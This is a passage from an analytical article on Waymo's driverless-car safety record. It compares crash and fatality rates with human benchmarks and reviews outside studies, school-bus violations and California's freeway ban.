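Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark from police records and traffic counts in the counties where the cars operate, including only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes, to match the way Waymo counts its own. Nationally, human drivers have 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so comparing Waymo's rate with the crash figure would make its cars look about 1.7 times as dangerous relative to human drivers as they are.

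About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so the researchers raise the benchmark for injury crashes to compensate. They don't correct for underreporting in the benchmarks for serious-injury crashes or crashes in which an airbag deploys. For all kinds of crash, they give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, which tend to be busy. They can't adjust for time of day because the traffic counts are annual averages.

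The count of three serious crashes may be too low. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report describes an incapacitating injury or a death, and it marks the crash as unknown if it hasn't obtained the report. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a federal report of a crash that could be such a case. In June 2026, a speeding SUV hit a stopped Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, and the SUV's driver went to the hospital with serious injuries. But even six serious crashes would be about 90% fewer than the benchmark.

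Waymo's published figures through December 2025 also imply three serious crashes, against 38 expected, so the next 100 million miles added none. If the cars' true crash rate had stayed the same, there was about a 17% chance of seeing no serious crashes over that distance, so the result doesn't show that the cars improved.

### Deaths

Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't report them separately. Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, counted three fatal collisions involving Waymo cars by late August 2026, and nobody had found the Waymo at fault in any of them.

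In January 2025 an SUV ran at high speed into a line of cars at a red light in San Francisco, where an empty Waymo was waiting with another car behind it. The crash killed one person and injured five, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. The next death was in Arizona in September 2025, when a motorcyclist hit a Waymo that was slowing for a right turn because a pedestrian was crossing the driveway, according to the company's report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*.

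The third crash happened in Dallas in August 2026. Police said an SUV hit a man who had entered the road, and that he fell into the opposite lane, where a Waymo hit him. Waymo said he struck the left rear of its car, which had detected him and slowed to about 5 mph (CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*).

Only the first two crashes happened before the end of June 2026. To judge whether two is a low number, one needs a human rate for the same kind of streets. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that American insurers fund, has published one. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in Waymo's areas, also leaving out freeways. Over Waymo's distance, that gives:

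4,895 ÷ 222 billion × 271.3 million = 6.0 fatal crashes

If Waymo's cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, the chance of two or fewer would be:

e^(−6) × (1 + 6 + 6²/2) = 6%

The record favours Waymo but falls just short of the usual 95% confidence standard. RAND's 275 million miles, which Waymo has almost driven, would be enough only if there had been no deaths. With the Dallas crash included, Waymo would need about 350 million miles in total, which it could reach around the end of 2026 if there are no more fatal crashes. The requirement isn't higher because the human rate used here counts every vehicle in a fatal crash, which makes it about twice the national death rate.

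Waymo also has indirect evidence. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator and replaced one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the cars don't make the mistakes that kill people now, but these simulations can't reveal fatal mistakes that only software would make.

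### The rate per hour

At 30 mph, the speed used for the other targets, Waymo's mileage converts to:

271.3 million miles ÷ 30 mph = 9.04 million hours

3 ÷ 9.04 million hours = 3.3e-7 serious crashes per hour

Three crashes are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% interval runs from 0.62 to 8.8 crashes over this distance, or from 7e-8 to 9.7e-7 per hour. There would be a 2.5% chance of three or more crashes if the true average were 0.62, and a 2.5% chance of three or fewer if it were 8.8. Even at 8.8 crashes, Waymo's cars would have 85% fewer serious crashes than the benchmark.

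| What the rate counts | Per vehicle hour | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, serious injury or worse | 6.4e-6 | |
| Waymo, serious injury or worse | 3.3e-7 | 7e-8 to 9.7e-7 |
| Human drivers, fatal crashes (from IIHS data) | 6.6e-7 | |
| Waymo, fatal crashes | 2.2e-7 | 2.7e-8 to 8e-7 |
| EU's indicative figure, deaths | 1e-7 | |
| Mobileye's target, deaths | 1e-9 | |

At a city speed of 15 mph, Waymo's rates and the human rates would all be half as high, but the two targets would not change.

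The EU's target of 1e-7 is within the interval for fatal crashes, so Waymo's cars may or may not meet it. Mobileye's target of 1e-9 is far below the interval. A fleet with that rate would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of two fatal crashes in 9 million hours.

That comparison is unfair if the target covers only deaths the car itself causes, as Mobileye's seems to. Waymo's cars have caused no such deaths so far, so the rule of three puts their rate below 3.3e-7 per hour. That upper limit is still more than three times the EU's figure and about 330 times Mobileye's.

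### Crashes are not system failures

In aviation, a failure rate measures how often the system itself fails. Waymo's statistics count every crash involving one of its cars, whoever causes it. This is the right way to compare the cars with human drivers, whose crash statistics also include crashes caused by others, but it is a poor measure of how often the software fails.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) shows how much the two counts can differ. A reporter read Waymo's descriptions of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag.

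| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction | 12 |
| Another vehicle or a cyclist hit a moving Waymo | 12 |
| Other vehicles crashed without touching the Waymo | 2 |
| Fault mixed or unclear | 4 |

The last group includes a crash in Santa Monica in January 2026, when a Waymo hit a child near a school at drop-off time. Waymo says that its car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before the impact and that a human driver could not have slowed as much. A careful human might already have been driving more slowly. The child had minor injuries, and the NTSB is still investigating.

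Crash counts can also miss failures. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo onto a San Francisco freeway that it wasn't qualified to use. The car stopped in a traffic lane just past an entrance ramp. About two minutes later an SUV tried to get around it and collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison leaves this crash out because the crash happened on a freeway and nothing touched the Waymo.

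If Waymo's software contributed to that crash and to the four with unclear fault, it contributed to five crashes in roughly 100 million miles, or about 1.5e-6 per hour. Insurance claims give a similar figure. Jang's paper on insurance pricing cites a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo that found two bodily injury claims in 25.3 million miles, or 2.4e-6 per hour. Both estimates rest on few events and include minor injuries, so they are weak evidence about deaths. They suggest that the software contributes to an injury about once or twice in a million hours.

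In the insurance study, Waymo also had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from recent model years. This comparison addresses the objection that Waymo's benchmark is too easy because new cars have better safety equipment than the average car.

### What outside researchers found

Teoh and colleagues at IIHS checked Waymo's record without using the company's benchmark. They started with the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA, which include many bumps that no human driver would report, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. The researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 22% of them to the police. Waymo's cars with no driver had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024.

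| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin result means little because it is based on only two crashes. The overall reduction in crashes with injuries was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%.

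Although the results agree, the methods differ greatly. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.49. In San Francisco, the figures are 6.71 and 1.27. IIHS counted only reported crashes and averaged over the whole urban area, including quiet suburbs where Waymo seldom drove. Compared with the IIHS figure, Waymo's current injury rate of 0.67 is a reduction of 55% rather than 82%. This probably understates the reduction, since Waymo's 0.67 includes injuries that nobody would have reported to the police. Waymo has an advantage under both benchmarks, but its size depends a good deal on which one is used.

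Injuries were reduced partly because 31 of the 64 Waymos had nobody inside. Empty cars can't account for the drop in crashes or in injuries to pedestrians.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, rather than their frequency. This needs no mileage data, so the study could include every company that files reports with NHTSA, but it can't show who crashes more often. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The share involving a single vehicle was also much smaller. In the more serious rear-end collisions, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit. Human drivers as a group hit and are hit equally often. Part of the difference could come from driverless cars braking abruptly and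 getting hit more, although Jang found no sign of this.

Jang used a language model to classify the reports. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car was the striking vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way from the written descriptions. The companies write those descriptions, and their wording seems to have influenced the model. IIHS and Understanding AI used human readers but also relied on the companies' descriptions, so their judgments about who caused a crash may favour the companies. Jang's rear-end figure avoids this problem because it uses the recorded points of contact.

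### Other companies

IIHS found 10 crashes involving Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, that a person would probably have reported. Some may have happened with a safety driver on board. Without the mileage, nobody can tell whether the crash rate is high (IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026)).

Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to March 2026. It redacts almost everything important in its reports, according to Understanding AI. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after the car launched in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

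California requires companies to report their test miles, which included 4.192 million without a driver in the year to November 2025, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have about one serious crash over that distance, so even having no serious crashes would prove almost nothing about the safety of a company that drove only part of it.

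Chinese companies such as Baidu and Pony.ai also run driverless taxis, but NHTSA's reporting order doesn't apply to crashes in China, so none of these studies can be extended to those companies.

One crash can matter more than a fleet's crash rate, as it did for Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Teoh and colleagues found 41 reportable crashes of its driverless cars, nearly all in 2023. That October, a car driven by a human hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet as it pulled over. California withdrew Cruise's driverless permits, and the company later gave up its robotaxi service.

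### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop sign is out. Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped for these buses, then drove past them. Austin's school district recorded 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing the street, and Atlanta's schools recorded six, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

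NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 into how Waymo's cars behave around school buses. Waymo finished updating the cars' software in November and announced a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles in December. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents under review had happened after the update. Waymo says it has improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March 2026. The NTSB is investigating separately (Engadget, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, 2026).

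A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone doesn't appear in crash statistics, so Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would be the same if its cars had stopped for every bus. Even if a car killed someone while passing a bus, the average would barely change, because encounters with school buses are a tiny part of all driving.

The violations look much worse when measured per encounter. Nobody has published how often Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus. If they met 2,500 in the two cities, 25 violations would be a failure rate of one in 100. If they met 250,000, it would be one in 10,000, still about 30 times the rate at which a perception network would match human drivers in the earlier city example. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, since the school-bus failures may come from planning instead of perception and may be less likely to kill someone.

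Waymo's cars share their software, so when one wrongly passes a bus, it reveals a fault in the whole fleet rather than an individual mistake like a human driver's. Koopman and Widen want companies to correct this kind of pattern however good their average safety is.

### Freeways

Waymo began taking passengers on California freeways in November 2025. In April and May 2026 some of its cars drove into closed construction zones, so it stopped using freeways and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. Its recall report described more than a dozen such incidents (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo returned to the freeways in July.

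On November 5, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety. The department noted that the incidents happened despite Waymo's corrections after May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026).

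Waymo said the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It then suspended driverless freeway trips in its other American markets too, but kept operating on surface streets (Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026)). The DMV will lift the restriction once Waymo shows it has corrected the problem (KPBS's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026)).

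Waymo's 95% reduction in serious crashes doesn't show how safe its cars are on freeways, because the comparison covers only surface streets. The company says it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. Cars travel much faster on freeways, and one that enters a closed lane may meet workers on foot. A fleet with an excellent record in one operational design domain can therefore have an unsafe fault in the next one it enters.
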